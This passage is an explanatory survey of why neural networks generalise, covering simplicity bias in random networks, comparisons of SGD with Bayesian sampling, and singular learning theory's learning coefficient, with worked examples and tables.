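In a deep tanh network, the bias towards simple functions depends on σw, which sets the spread of the initial weights. When σw is large, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, so similar inputs can end up with unrelated labels. Physicists call this the chaotic regime. In this regime, the prior over functions becomes uniform in the limit of infinitely many layers. A ReLU network has no chaotic regime, and its prior barely changes with σw.

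The main experiment used the seven-bit task described earlier, with half the inputs for training. They trained networks with ten layers of 40 tanh units and σw between 1 and 8 until they fit the training data perfectly, starting from 1,000 random initialisations for each target. On simple targets, the networks with σw = 8 made significantly more test errors than those with σw = 1. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and on very complex targets both did badly. The networks with σw = 1 usually learned a function simpler than the target, while those with σw = 8 usually learned a more complex one.

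σw = 8 does surprisingly badly, given that Mingard and colleagues estimate its prior still makes the simplest functions about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But complex functions far outnumber simple ones, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^−K, the two factors cancel, and every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. If the probability is instead proportional to 2^(−αK), with α less than 1, the total grows as 2^((1−α)K). For α = 0.8, an extra 100 bits of complexity multiplies the total by 2^20, or about a million. A random draw will then almost always be complex, even though each simple function is far more probable than each complex one.

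The measured priors fit this account, with total probability nearly flat across complexities for σw = 1 and concentrated at the complex end for σw = 8. Zipf's law expresses the same balance. About 2^K functions are at least as simple as one with complexity K, so its rank is about 2^K, and a probability proportional to 1/rank is proportional to 2^−K. Mingard's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, argues that efficient learning requires a prior close to Zipf's law, because a flatter prior leaves persistent errors and a steeper one underfits many targets.

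In another experiment, Mingard and colleagues discarded every function above a chosen complexity. When this limit was below the target's complexity, the learners usually couldn't fit the training data. The error was lowest when the limit equalled the target's complexity. As the limit rose further, the error of a learner that picks uniformly among the fitting functions grew linearly, while the error of the σw = 1 network hardly changed, because its prior already gave little weight to needlessly complex functions.

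To test whether the difference came from the prior or from a large σw disrupting training, they predicted the complexity of the learned functions without training any networks. For each level of complexity, they multiplied its total prior probability by the chance that the most accurate functions at that level would fit the training set. For both values of σw, the predictions matched the main trends in the complexity of the functions that trained networks found. This makes it much more plausible that the prior causes the difference.

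The image experiments support the same conclusion, but less directly. Fully connected tanh networks, trained on 1,000 images from MNIST or 5,000 from CIFAR-10, made more test errors as σw or the number of layers increased. On MNIST, random networks with σw = 2 also produced more complex functions than those with σw = 1, as measured by the critical sample ratio, which estimates how densely the boundaries between classes are packed. When Mingard and colleagues corrupted 25 or 50 per cent of the training labels, the more strongly biased networks lost some of their advantage. However, the function space is too large here to repeat the prediction. Different complexity measures agree on Boolean functions, but Mingard and colleagues knew of no check that they also agree on these image sets.

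### Simple in what sense?

LZ complexity predicts which functions are frequent, but it has no obvious connection to how a network works. For his thesis, Mingard built a small network in which the connection between complexity and the network's workings is explicit. It uses formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which join clauses with OR. Each clause joins conditions on single bits with AND. The complexity of a function is the number of conditions in its shortest such formula. Copying one bit takes one condition. The majority of three bits takes six, because both bits must be 1 in at least one of the three pairs. The parity of three bits takes twelve, because the formula has to specify all three bits of each of the four inputs with an odd number of ones.

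In Mingard's network, every first-layer weight is −1, 0 or 1, and every hidden unit stands for one clause. A weight of 1 means that the input bit must be 1, −1 means that it must be 0, and 0 means that it doesn't matter. The output layer combines the clauses with OR and may negate the result. The length of the formula is the number of non-zero first-layer weights, so the shortest formula for a function corresponds to the fewest non-zero first-layer weights that compute it.

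Mingard sampled 10^8 such networks with four input bits and found all but 631 of the 65,536 possible functions. Functions with short formulas generally appeared much more often. One reason is that a short clause makes many longer ones redundant. If the formula already contains the clause "the first bit is 1", we can add any clause that includes this condition without changing the function.

But formula length does not fully explain how common a function is, because parity functions were rarer than other functions with formulas of the same length. Suppose a network with seven input bits and 128 hidden units has to compute the parity of all seven bits. A clause that leaves out any bit would hold for inputs of both parities, so every hidden unit must either have only zero weights or match exactly one of the 64 inputs with the right parity. A random unit does this with probability 65/3⁷, or about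 3 per cent, and all 128 units do it with probability 2^−649. A uniform prior over functions would give parity a probability of 2^−128. This network therefore makes parity far less probable than the average function, even though parity has a very short program.

Training gave matching results. Mingard used a sampler that draws weights in proportion to their posterior probability. It eventually learned the parity of up to four of the seven bits, but it never did better than chance for six or seven. For seven, more data lowered the test accuracy, probably because flipping any single bit changes the parity, so the training examples most similar to a new input all have the opposite label. Weight decay strengthened the preference for short formulas, and with it the sampler found the exact eight-clause formula for the parity of four bits.

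The same network shows that simplicity bias by itself can contribute little to learning. With seven input bits and 128 hidden units, each input satisfies 7.5 random clauses on average, so the OR of all the clauses is nearly always true. Most draws therefore compute a constant function. Training data that contain both labels rule out the constant functions, and learning then depends on the relative probabilities of the remaining functions.

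### Which components produce the bias?

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks do not inherently favour simplicity. They drew networks with random weights, evaluated each on a grid of points, and measured the complexity of the resulting pattern by the frequencies of its component waves, the order of its component polynomials, and how well it compresses. The three measures largely agreed. The table shows how network design affected them.

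| Component | Effect on the complexity of random networks |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Low complexity at any depth and any size of weights |
| GELU, Swish, SELU (smooth relatives of ReLU) | Low complexity, rising slightly with depth and weight size |
| Tanh, Gaussian, sine | Complexity rises steeply with depth and weight size |
| More units per layer | No effect |
| Layer normalisation (rescales each layer's values to a standard mean and spread) | Removes the effect of weight size |
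| Residual connections (add a layer's input to its output) | Very low complexity at any depth |
| Multiplying internal values together | Higher complexity |

Teney and colleagues also built a model with no preference among frequencies. Its weights set the strengths and positions of a fixed collection of sine waves, and with random weights its output looks like white noise. This model has a short description, and gradient descent can train it, but they found it practically useless for learning. So a simple parameter–function map is not enough to produce a useful simplicity bias.

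Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have components with opposite effects on complexity. Attention, which relates different parts of a text, raises it by multiplying internal values together, while layer normalisation and residual connections keep it down. Teney and colleagues tested an untrained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by drawing random weights 1,000 times and generating 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) each time. The sequences were relatively compressible. Replacing the model's GELU units with ReLU made them simpler, and tanh or sine made them more complex, as in the smaller networks. The model always generated its most probable next token, which may encourage repetition, but this can't easily explain the differences between the variants. The experiment measured generated sequences rather than P(f), so it is weaker evidence than the Boolean experiments.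 Mingard and colleagues think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from further biases that training adds.

The parameterisation can thus favour simple functions before any training, but people's choices affect how strongly it does so and which simple functions it favours. Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLU, residual connections and layer normalisation became popular because researchers kept the architectures that worked on real data. If so, human judgement about which problems matter has helped shape the bias, even though nobody wrote it into the networks.

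## Does gradient descent follow the bias of the parameterisation?

The experiments with random weights use a learner that draws weight settings at random and keeps those that fit the training set S. It therefore finds each function f with the Bayesian posterior probability P(f | S). Singular learning theory also describes a Bayesian learner. In practice, people hardly ever use such a learner and train networks with SGD instead. If SGD mostly finds functions that a Bayesian learner would rarely find, we can't learn much about trained networks from either the experiments or the theory.

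### What agreement would require

P_SGD(f | S) is the probability that training on S, from randomly drawn starting weights, ends at weights that compute f. The two learners agree if this is close to P(f | S) for the functions that carry most of the probability, even if they reach different weights. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) describes both quantities in terms of volume. P(f | S) reflects the size of the region of weights that compute f, and P_SGD(f | S) reflects the size of f's basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which training ends at f. For an arbitrary learner, a function with a large region does not necessarily have a large basin.

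A linear model illustrates how gradient descent and Bayesian learning can differ and how they can agree. Suppose the model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one training example, with input (1, 2) and target 5. All weights on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit this example. The gradient of the squared error is always a multiple of (1, 2), so gradient descent can only move the weights along that direction. From (0, 0) it always ends at (1, 2), the minimum-norm solution. If a Bayesian learner has a Gaussian prior centred on zero, with the same spread in every direction, its posterior covers the whole line and is centred on (1, 2).

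If we draw the starting weights from that same Gaussian, gradient descent corrects the part along (1, 2) and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. The end points follow the Bayesian posterior exactly, and the same holds for any linear model that can fit its data perfectly. So the well-known bias towards minimum-norm solutions depends on starting at or near zero. This argument fails for deep networks, because the direction of each example's gradient changes as the weights move.

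Gradient descent has a bias in classification that random starting weights don't remove. Mingard and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Soudry and colleagues that SGD on an unregularised linear classifier finds the maximum-margin solution, the boundary farthest from the nearest training points. A sampler that only checks the labels, by contrast, accepts any boundary that separates the classes, whatever its margin.

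The noise in SGD could also make its results agree with the Bayesian posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) compares SGD with the Langevin equation, which describes a particle that rolls downhill while receiving random kicks. In the long run, at the right temperature, the particle visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The noise from SGD's random batches would act like these kicks if it were equally strong in every direction and everywhere in weight space. According to *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017), SGD with a constant learning rate (the size of its steps) ends up bouncing around an optimum, and can be tuned so that the bouncing approximates a posterior. But this result applies only around one optimum, so we can't use it to determine which function training reaches.

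Mingard and colleagues are cautious about the comparison, because the noise in SGD differs between directions and the long run may take prohibitively long to reach. They stopped most of their training runs as soon as the training error reached zero. They find a closer analogy in the evolution of RNA, where a search tends to find common shapes first and may never reach the rare ones.

### Counting the functions that SGD finds

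In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units to tell even digits from odd ones. They used 10,000 MNIST images for training and identified each function by its labels on 100 test images. About 10^30 such functions fit the training set. They trained the network a million times, each time from new starting weights, and counted how often each function appeared. For comparison, they drew a million functions from the Bayesian posterior, which they approximated by treating the layers as infinitely wide.

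The two samples had 913 functions in common. These accounted for 97.70 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the Bayesian draws. The same few tens of functions made up 90 per cent of the probability in each sample. The average test error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the Bayesian sampler. Mingard and colleagues also found strong correlations for convolutional networks on images of clothing, for a network that classified film reviews and for four variants of SGD.

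For a typical function in this comparison, the two probabilities differed by less than a factor of ten. That would be a poor match if the functions had similar probabilities, but the posterior is extremely uneven. Suppose that a simple function is 10^20 times as probable as a complex one, and that SGD finds the simple one a tenth as often as the sampler does and the complex one ten times as often. SGD still finds the simple function 10^18 times as often as the complex one. If the simple function were only five times as probable, the same distortions would make the complex function 20 times as common as the simple one. A very uneven P(f) can therefore hide real differences between SGD and the sampler.

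Mingard and colleagues found such differences when they gave 20 per cent of the training images random labels, which makes the posterior less uneven. The average test error was then 5.80 per cent for the Bayesian sampler and 13.4 per cent for the trained networks. In the Bayesian sample, 99.3 per cent of the draws gave functions that also appeared among the training runs, but only 24.3 per cent of the training runs ended at functions that appeared in the Bayesian sample. With clean labels, the two methods agreed more closely as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

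The study's main weakness is its infinite-width approximation. Mingard and colleagues cite Wenzel and colleagues (2020), who found larger differences when they approximated Bayesian networks of finite width. The counts also cover only functions common enough to turn up in a sample. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that they are conjecturing that SGD avoids the very bad functions as strongly as the Bayesian sampler does.

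### Training by guessing

Running the random search on an actual network avoids the approximation. In *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) first used a "poisoned" loss to make networks fit 11 training examples but fail on five test examples. Ordinary training doesn't lead to such solutions, and they asked whether SGD is the reason. One alternative they tested was guess and check, which redraws all the weights at random until the network labels every training example correctly. They reported that their gradient-free methods reached a test accuracy comparable to SGD's on small training sets. They proposed the volume hypothesis, which is that among the weight settings with low training loss, those that generalise well occupy far more volume than those that don't.

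Guessing is feasible only for tiny tasks. If a network's labels were coin tosses, it would fit 16 two-class examples once in 65,536 draws, and 32 examples once in about four billion.

*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) found a flaw in the comparison. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights of this size give large outputs, so the loss is close to zero once the network labels every training point correctly. The gradients then vanish and training practically stops while the decision boundary is still close to the training points. Guess and check doesn't have this problem, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network doesn't change the labels it predicts. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, and 2,000 networks per method, SGD scored 83.6 per cent from these starting weights and guess and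 check scored 82.8 per cent. From properly scaled starting weights, SGD scored 96.3 per cent.

In their experiments, which used at most 32 training images, Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guessing. SGD improved nearly all of these networks, even though they already fitted the training data perfectly. Making the networks wider increased the margins and test accuracy with SGD but hardly affected the results of guessing, so Peleg and Hein attribute this benefit to the optimiser. Making the networks deeper worsened the results of guessing and either worsened those of SGD or left them unchanged, which they attribute to the architecture.

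This overturns the claim that guessing matches SGD on small samples, but the parameterisation still accounts for much of the performance. Guessing scored about 33 points above chance on the two digits, and SGD added another 13 or 14. Teney and colleagues reproduced the original guessing result with a different loss function, but could not do so with their model that has no preference among frequencies. Random weights that fit the data are therefore good solutions only if the parameterisation is suitably biased.

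Two studies from 2026 extend the comparison to larger training sets. Yang and colleagues used methods from molecular dynamics to estimate how much of weight space corresponds to each level of training and test performance. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), the typical well-fitting network in many of Yang and colleagues' models did at least as well as carefully optimised SGD, though in one example the advantage disappeared at large widths. Pakman and colleagues suspected that training set size explained the conflict with Peleg and Hein's results, and they examined sizes in between.

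They used three small convolutional networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either −1 or 1, and all ten classes of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Let g(A, Q) be the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. Nobody can count 2^76,000 settings, so they estimated g with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk that flips a few weights at a time:

1. From a setting with accuracies (A, Q), propose a nearby one with accuracies (A′, Q′).
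2. Accept it with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or with certainty if this ratio exceeds 1, using the current estimates of g.
3. Raise the estimate for the pair of accuracies where the walk now stands.

These rules push the walk away from common pairs and towards rare ones. The increases shrink as the visits even out, until the estimates are correct up to a common factor. The longest run took 645 hours. Among the settings with no training errors, Pakman and colleagues then looked for the test accuracy at which g is largest, because a random draw from those settings would almost certainly have a test accuracy near that value. The table shows their test accuracies for the smallest network, in per cent. "Gradient descent" uses all the training images at every step.

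| Data | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

Across all three networks, gradient descent was 17 to 30 percentage points more accurate than random sampling with 30 images, and 5 to 14 points more accurate with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias dominates when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate, but the trend is less clear than this suggests. In four of the twelve comparisons, the gap grew again between 300 and 600 images. A gap in points also tends to shrink when both accuracies approach 100 per cent. With the smallest network on MNIST, random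 sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, this ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

Gradient descent without random batches usually did better than SGD here, so noise from the batches can't explain the advantage over sampling. Pakman and colleagues warn that networks with binary weights differ from ordinary ones. Their results are consistent with Mingard and colleagues' finding that agreement tightens with more data, but there is still no direct comparison for a network of ordinary size and weights.

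### How much the gap matters

Skalse, a co-author of the 2020 comparison, considers gradient descent empirically quite similar to Bayesian sampling. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, he therefore rejects the common complaint that the theory describes Bayesian learners rather than networks trained by gradient descent. To a first approximation, he says, SGD samples uniformly from the weight settings that fit the data and lie close enough to the origin. He adds that changing the optimiser usually affects generalisation much less than changing the architecture.

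Comparing trained networks with chance gives evidence that gradient descent follows the bias of the parameterisation. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* describes training one image network with 11 gradient methods and 2 other methods. Every trained version generalised far better than a linear model. In the even-or-odd task, Mingard and colleagues used Adam, a popular variant of SGD, and found a test error of 1.13 per cent with batches of 32 images and 2.67 per cent with batches of 512. Making the learning rate four times as large reduced the error for batches of 512 to 2.14 per cent. With squared error as the loss, larger batches lowered the error instead of raising it. The choice of batch size can therefore more than double the error, which matters in practice, but a random guess would be wrong half the time. Mingard and colleagues therefore separate why networks generalise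 at all from how tuning makes them generalise better, and they claim the function prior as the main answer only to the first question.

Solutions with similar error rates can still differ. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) compares SGD with a quasi-Newton method, which doesn't use random batches and chooses its steps using the curvature of the loss. The choice of optimiser greatly affected the kind of solution found, and SGD's solutions tended to have lower loss barriers between them. The comparison is between weights, and networks with different weights can still compute similar functions.

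Dmitry Vaintrob objected to Skalse's view in the discussion under the post, arguing that the distinction between SGD and sampling is much more important than many people realise. His example is modular addition, in which a network learns to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by a fixed number. Networks can learn a general method for this task, but sometimes they only memorise the training examples. Vaintrob thinks nobody can explain this without treating SGD and sampling as very different. Skalse replied that the memorising solution also has some posterior weight, so a sampler would find it now and then too, and asked whether SGD finds it much more often than the posterior predicts.

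The right test is to compare each solution's posterior weight with how often training finds it. If the general solution had 1,000 times the posterior weight of the memorising one, a sampler would memorise in about one run in 1,000. A network that memorised in half its runs would then show that SGD does not approximate the sampler on this task. Vaintrob's comment gives neither the weights nor the frequencies. The experiment with 20 per cent random labels gives both for a different task, where SGD departed widely from the sampler and generalised worse. Grokking, in which a network switches from memorising to generalising long after it has fitted the training data, also suggests that when training stops can decide which solution we get.

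Murfet told Skalse that he probably saw the gap between Bayesian learning and SGD as bigger than Skalse did. In his conversation with Filan, he explained that "learning" means different things in the two settings. A Bayesian learner's posterior shifts as the number of examples grows, and singular learning theory predicts that it can jump from one kind of solution to another. In SGD, the weights change step by step during training, and Murfet said that there is not yet a rigorous argument for expecting similar jumps there. His group treated them as a prediction to test, and found that a language model with about three million parameters trained in four or five distinct stages.

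## What does singular learning theory prove?

Singular learning theory gives the rate at which a Bayesian learner approaches the truth as examples accumulate. The classical formula for this rate uses d/2, where d is the number of weights. Sumio Watanabe's theorems replace d/2 with the learning coefficient λ, which can be much smaller.

### Almost correct weights

Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, starts with three ingredients:

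- The model p(x | w) is the probability that the network with weights w gives to an observation x. If the examples have labels, x stands for an input together with its label.
- The truth q(x) is the distribution that produces the observations.
- The prior φ(w) is a distribution over weights, as before.

The divergence between the truth and the model with weights w is

K(w) = the average of log(q(x)/p(x | w)) over observations x drawn from q.

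K(w) is the extra log loss per example from predicting with w instead of with the truth. It is zero when the model reproduces the truth exactly, and it is unrelated to the Kolmogorov complexity K(f). Logarithms are now natural, so losses are in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If a network predicts a number and the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, K(w) is half the mean squared difference between the network's output and the correct function's output.

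Now let V(t) be the prior probability that K(w) is less than t. This is the volume of the almost correct weights, with t as the tolerated error. For small t, it follows the volume law

V(t) ≈ c · t^λ · (−log t)^(m−1),

where c is a positive constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. If λ is small, the almost correct weights remain relatively plentiful as we tolerate less error.

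Some small examples show how this works. Suppose that each weight lies between −1 and 1 and the prior is uniform.

- For K = w², the error is below t when |w| < √t. So V(t) = t^(1/2), which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1.
- For K = w⁴, the error is below t when |w| < t^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Only w = 0 is exactly right, as before, but the loss rises more slowly around it.
- For K = w₁²w₂², every point on the two axes is exactly right. The error is below t when |w₁w₂| < √t. For a given w₁, the qualifying share of w₂ values is √t/|w₁|, or all of them if |w₁| < √t. Averaging over w₁ gives V(t) = √t · (1 − ½ log t), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.
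- For K = w₁² + … + w_d², the qualifying weights fill a ball of radius √t. Its volume is proportional to t^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and m = 1.

| K | λ | m | V(t) at t = 10^−4 | V(t) at t = 10^−8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 0.00008 | 0.000000008 |
| w₁²w₂² | 1/2 | 2 | 0.056 | 0.0010 |

A model is regular if exactly one weight setting reproduces the truth and K curves upwards in every direction around it. Near that setting, K looks like the sum of squares, so λ = d/2. All other models are singular. In the simplest singular case, K depends on only d′ of the d directions. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) shows that λ is then d′/2, which is why people describe 2λ as the effective number of parameters. But 2λ need not be a whole number. For example, it is one half when K = w⁴,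 even though K depends on the model's only weight.

In the last row of the table, two valleys of constant loss cross, but λ is still 1/2, the same as for a single valley in two dimensions, such as K = w₁². The crossing only raises m from 1 to 2. This example doesn't fit Skalse's informal summary of the theory, which says that the effective number of parameters falls further where two valleys cross. Some crossings do lower λ. When three valleys meet at a point, as in K = w₁²w₂²(w₁ + w₂)², λ falls to 1/3, according to Pepin Lehalleur's *Singular learning theory* (2024).

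In most models K has a more complicated form. Watanabe then uses a theorem by Heisuke Hironaka to cover the weight space with patches of new coordinates u₁, …, u_d. In each patch, K becomes a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) × … × u_d^(2k_d). The prior, multiplied by the factor by which the new coordinates stretch volume, behaves like |u₁|^(h₁) × … × |u_d|^(h_d). λ is the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ) across all patches, and m is the largest number of coordinates that reach this value in a single patch.

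For example, take K = w₁² + w₂² and set w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₁u₂. Then K = u₁²(1 + u₂²). The factor in brackets is never zero, so it doesn't affect λ. The factor u₁² gives k₁ = 1. The new coordinates scale volume by |u₁|, so h₁ = 1. Therefore λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which agrees with d/2.

### The two theorems

The theorems need four assumptions:

1. The examples come independently from q.
2. The weights lie in a closed and bounded set, and K is analytic, meaning that around every point it equals a convergent power series.
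3. The log-ratio log(q(x)/p(x | w)) has a mean square of at most a constant times K(w). Watanabe calls this relatively finite variance. It always holds if some weight setting reproduces the truth exactly.
4. The prior density is positive at the best weights.

The first theorem concerns the free energy Fₙ. This is minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the n observed examples before seeing them, which is an average over all weights drawn from the prior. Let Lₙ(w) be the average log loss of the weights w on the n examples, and let w₀ be a best weight setting. Then

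Fₙ = n·Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + Rₙ, where the remainder Rₙ stays bounded in probability as n grows.

We can get most of this formula from the volume law. After n examples, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density at w by roughly e^(−nK(w)), relative to a perfect weight setting. This factor is close to 1 when K(w) is well below 1/n and close to 0 when K(w) is well above it. Its average over the prior is therefore roughly V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). The negative logarithm of this average gives the two middle terms.

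This shortcut ignores the random fluctuations that make the loss on n examples differ from the true loss. We have to measure these fluctuations relative to the square root of K(w), but at a perfect weight setting both are zero, so the ratio is undefined. Watanabe shows that the ratio becomes well defined in Hironaka's coordinates and that the fluctuations affect only the bounded remainder.

Free energy is also the total log loss of a learner that predicts the examples one at a time. For a finite set of functions and exact labels, this total was −log P(f), where P(f) is the prior probability of the target function. With continuous weights, the prior probability of matching the truth exactly is usually zero, so we need a tolerance. In the theorem the tolerance is 1/n, and roughly −log V(1/n) takes the place of −log P(f). This term grows with n because the learner can always refine its estimate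 further.

The second theorem concerns the Bayesian generalisation error Gₙ. The learner averages the predictions of all weights according to its posterior, and Gₙ is the divergence between the truth and this averaged prediction. Averaged over possible training sets,

E[Gₙ] = λ/n + terms that shrink faster than 1/n,

provided that some weights reproduce the truth. If none do, the formula gives the excess over the lowest loss that the model can achieve. The two theorems fit together because the expected loss on the next example is the expected increase in free energy, and λ log(n + 1) − λ log n is about λ/n. But Watanabe needs a separate proof, because the first theorem doesn't rule out small changes in the remainder from one n to the next.

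### Why the classical penalty fails

In the regular case, the complexity term is (d/2) log n, as in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). The BIC is derived by approximating the posterior with a Gaussian around the single best weight setting. Computing the volume of this Gaussian requires dividing by the square root of the determinant of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of K. If K is flat in some direction, the determinant is zero and the calculation fails. Murfet and colleagues point out that in fully connected ReLU networks, this determinant is zero at every weight setting that reproduces the truth.

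Suppose that a network has d = 500,000 weights and n = 50,000 training examples. The regular formula gives an error of d/2n = 5 nats per example. A blind guess among ten classes costs only 2.3 nats, so this prediction is useless, and the formula is in any case only reliable when n is much larger than d. If λ were 1,000, the predicted error would be 0.02 nats. (The 1,000 is only for illustration.)

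The BIC penalty for this network is 250,000 × log 50,000, or about 2.7 million nats. Blind guessing has a total loss of about 115,000 nats on the training set, so it would score better under the BIC than the network even if the network labeled every example perfectly. With λ = 1,000, the penalty is about 10,800 nats, or 0.22 per example, and the network scores better than guessing if its predictions are good.

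The theorems explain how an overparameterised model can generalise. Each additional weight adds 1/(2n) to the error of a regular model, but may add nothing to the error of a singular one. λ is at most d/2 when some weights reproduce the true distribution and the prior is positive at those weights, and how far it falls below d/2 depends on the redundancies of the particular network.

### Trading accuracy against λ

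The free energy formula also holds if we restrict the average to a region around one solution and replace λ by the local learning coefficient, which is the same exponent computed only near that solution. The global λ is the smallest of the local ones. The difference between the free energies of two regions is the logarithm of their posterior odds.

When several solutions reproduce the truth exactly, the posterior share of the most degenerate ones, those with the smallest local λ, grows with n (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI Safety*). If two such solutions differ by 1 in λ, the odds in favour of the solution with the lower λ grow in proportion to n.

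If the solutions differ in accuracy, the learner trades accuracy against λ. Suppose solution B's loss is 0.001 nats lower than solution A's, but its λ is 10 higher. B's greater accuracy gives it an advantage of 0.001n nats, and A's lower λ gives it an advantage of 10 log n nats, ignoring the smaller terms.

| Examples n | Worth of B's accuracy | Worth of A's lower λ | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
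| 10,000 | 10 | 92 | A, by 82 nats |
| 50,000 | 50 | 108 | A, by 58 nats |
| 117,000 | 117 | 117 | neither |
| 500,000 | 500 | 131 | B, by 369 nats |

A lead of 58 nats means odds of about 10^25 to 1, so the posterior stays almost entirely on the less accurate solution until n approaches 117,000. It then switches to B over a fairly short range of n. Murfet's group calls this kind of jump a phase transition of the Bayesian posterior.

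The switching point also depends on the bounded remainders. If B's remainder were 10 nats larger than A's, which corresponds to about 22,000 times less prior probability near B, the switch would come at about 128,000 instead. The table assumes relatively finite variance around A. This is not guaranteed, because A does not reproduce the truth, and Watanabe warns that free energy can follow a different formula for a singular model without this property.

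### A cost of refinement

λ is the rate at which V(t) shrinks as t falls. The overall size of a region affects only the constant c in the volume law, and therefore only the bounded part of the free energy. In the discussion under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet objected to interpreting a low λ as a large basin that random weights are more likely to hit.

He suggested thinking of λ as an amount of information, measured in bits. Suppose we know a weight setting with K(w) < 1/n and want one with K(w) < 1/(n + 1). The volume of acceptable weights shrinks by a factor of about (1 + 1/n)^λ, so specifying a weight setting in the smaller region takes about λ/n nats of extra information. This is also the leading term of the generalisation error. Equivalently, when m = 1, halving the tolerated error takes λ more bits. That is half a bit for K = w², a quarter of a bit for K = w⁴, and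 250,000 bits for a regular model with 500,000 weights. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, 2025) makes a related connection rigorous by proving that there is a two-part code whose excess length for large n involves the local learning coefficient.

For example, we can compare a wide basin, K = w²/10,000, with a narrower one, K = w⁴, again with a uniform prior between −1 and 1.

| Tolerated error t | V(t) for K = w²/10,000 | V(t) for K = w⁴ |
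|---|---|---|
| 10^−4 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10^−8 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10^−12 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

The wide basin has λ = 1/2 and the narrow one has λ = 1/4. The narrow basin has more volume in the limit, as Murfet's reading implies, but the volumes are equal only at t = 10^−8, which corresponds to about 100 million examples. With 50,000 examples, the wide basin still has about seven times the volume. Basin size can therefore affect which solution the learner favors at a realistic n, even though it is irrelevant in the limit.

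The example also shows how λ differs from flatness. Researchers have long suspected that flat minima generalise well, and they often measure flatness by the second derivatives of the loss. Dividing w² by 10,000 makes the minimum much flatter but leaves λ unchanged. Rescaling a weight also changes the second derivatives, even though the network can still compute the same functions. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) points out that λ stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse.

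### One weight setting instead of an average

The λ/n theorem is about a learner that averages over its whole posterior. Training a network gives a single weight setting, whose error can follow a different formula even if the training method approximates Bayesian learning well.

If we draw one weight setting at random from the posterior, its expected loss is, for large n, about

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is the lowest loss the model can achieve. Murfet used this formula in his exchange with Skalse. The new quantity, ν, is the singular fluctuation. To compute it, take the log-probability of a fresh example under weights drawn from the posterior, and find its variance across the draws. Average this variance over examples, multiply by n/2, and let n grow. ν is large if posterior draws that fit the training data about equally well disagree about new examples.

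ν also determines the gap between training and test performance. Watanabe proves that the expected training loss of the averaged prediction is about L₀ + (λ − 2ν)/n, whereas its expected loss on new data is about L₀ + λ/n. The gap is therefore 2ν/n. Since we can estimate ν from the posterior and the training data, we can predict the test loss without knowing the truth.

Murfet and colleagues explain that the single weight setting that fits the training data best has an expected error of about C/n, where C is the expected maximum of a certain random process. In regular models C = λ = d/2, so averaging and choosing the best fit give the same leading term. In singular models C is generally larger than λ, so a learner that settles on one best fit can lose much of the benefit of degeneracy. If gradient descent behaves more like choosing the best fit than like drawing from the posterior, the λ/n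 theorem is too optimistic about trained networks.

Muta and Imaizumi prove two results about λ that don't depend on how the learner works. If the loss is analytic, the number of directions in which it has ordinary quadratic curvature around a local minimum is at most 2λ. Their second result counts how many loss functions we need so that every loss function near a perfect solution lies within a distance τ of one of them. For τ above some threshold ρ, this number is at most

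(1 + C′/(τ − ρ))^(2λ),

with a constant C′. Counts of this kind limit the gap between training and true error for any learner that stays in the neighbourhood. The number of weights does not appear explicitly, although C′ and ρ may still depend on it. These results give λ a role outside Bayesian learning, but they don't show that gradient descent prefers solutions with low λ.

### Networks with corners

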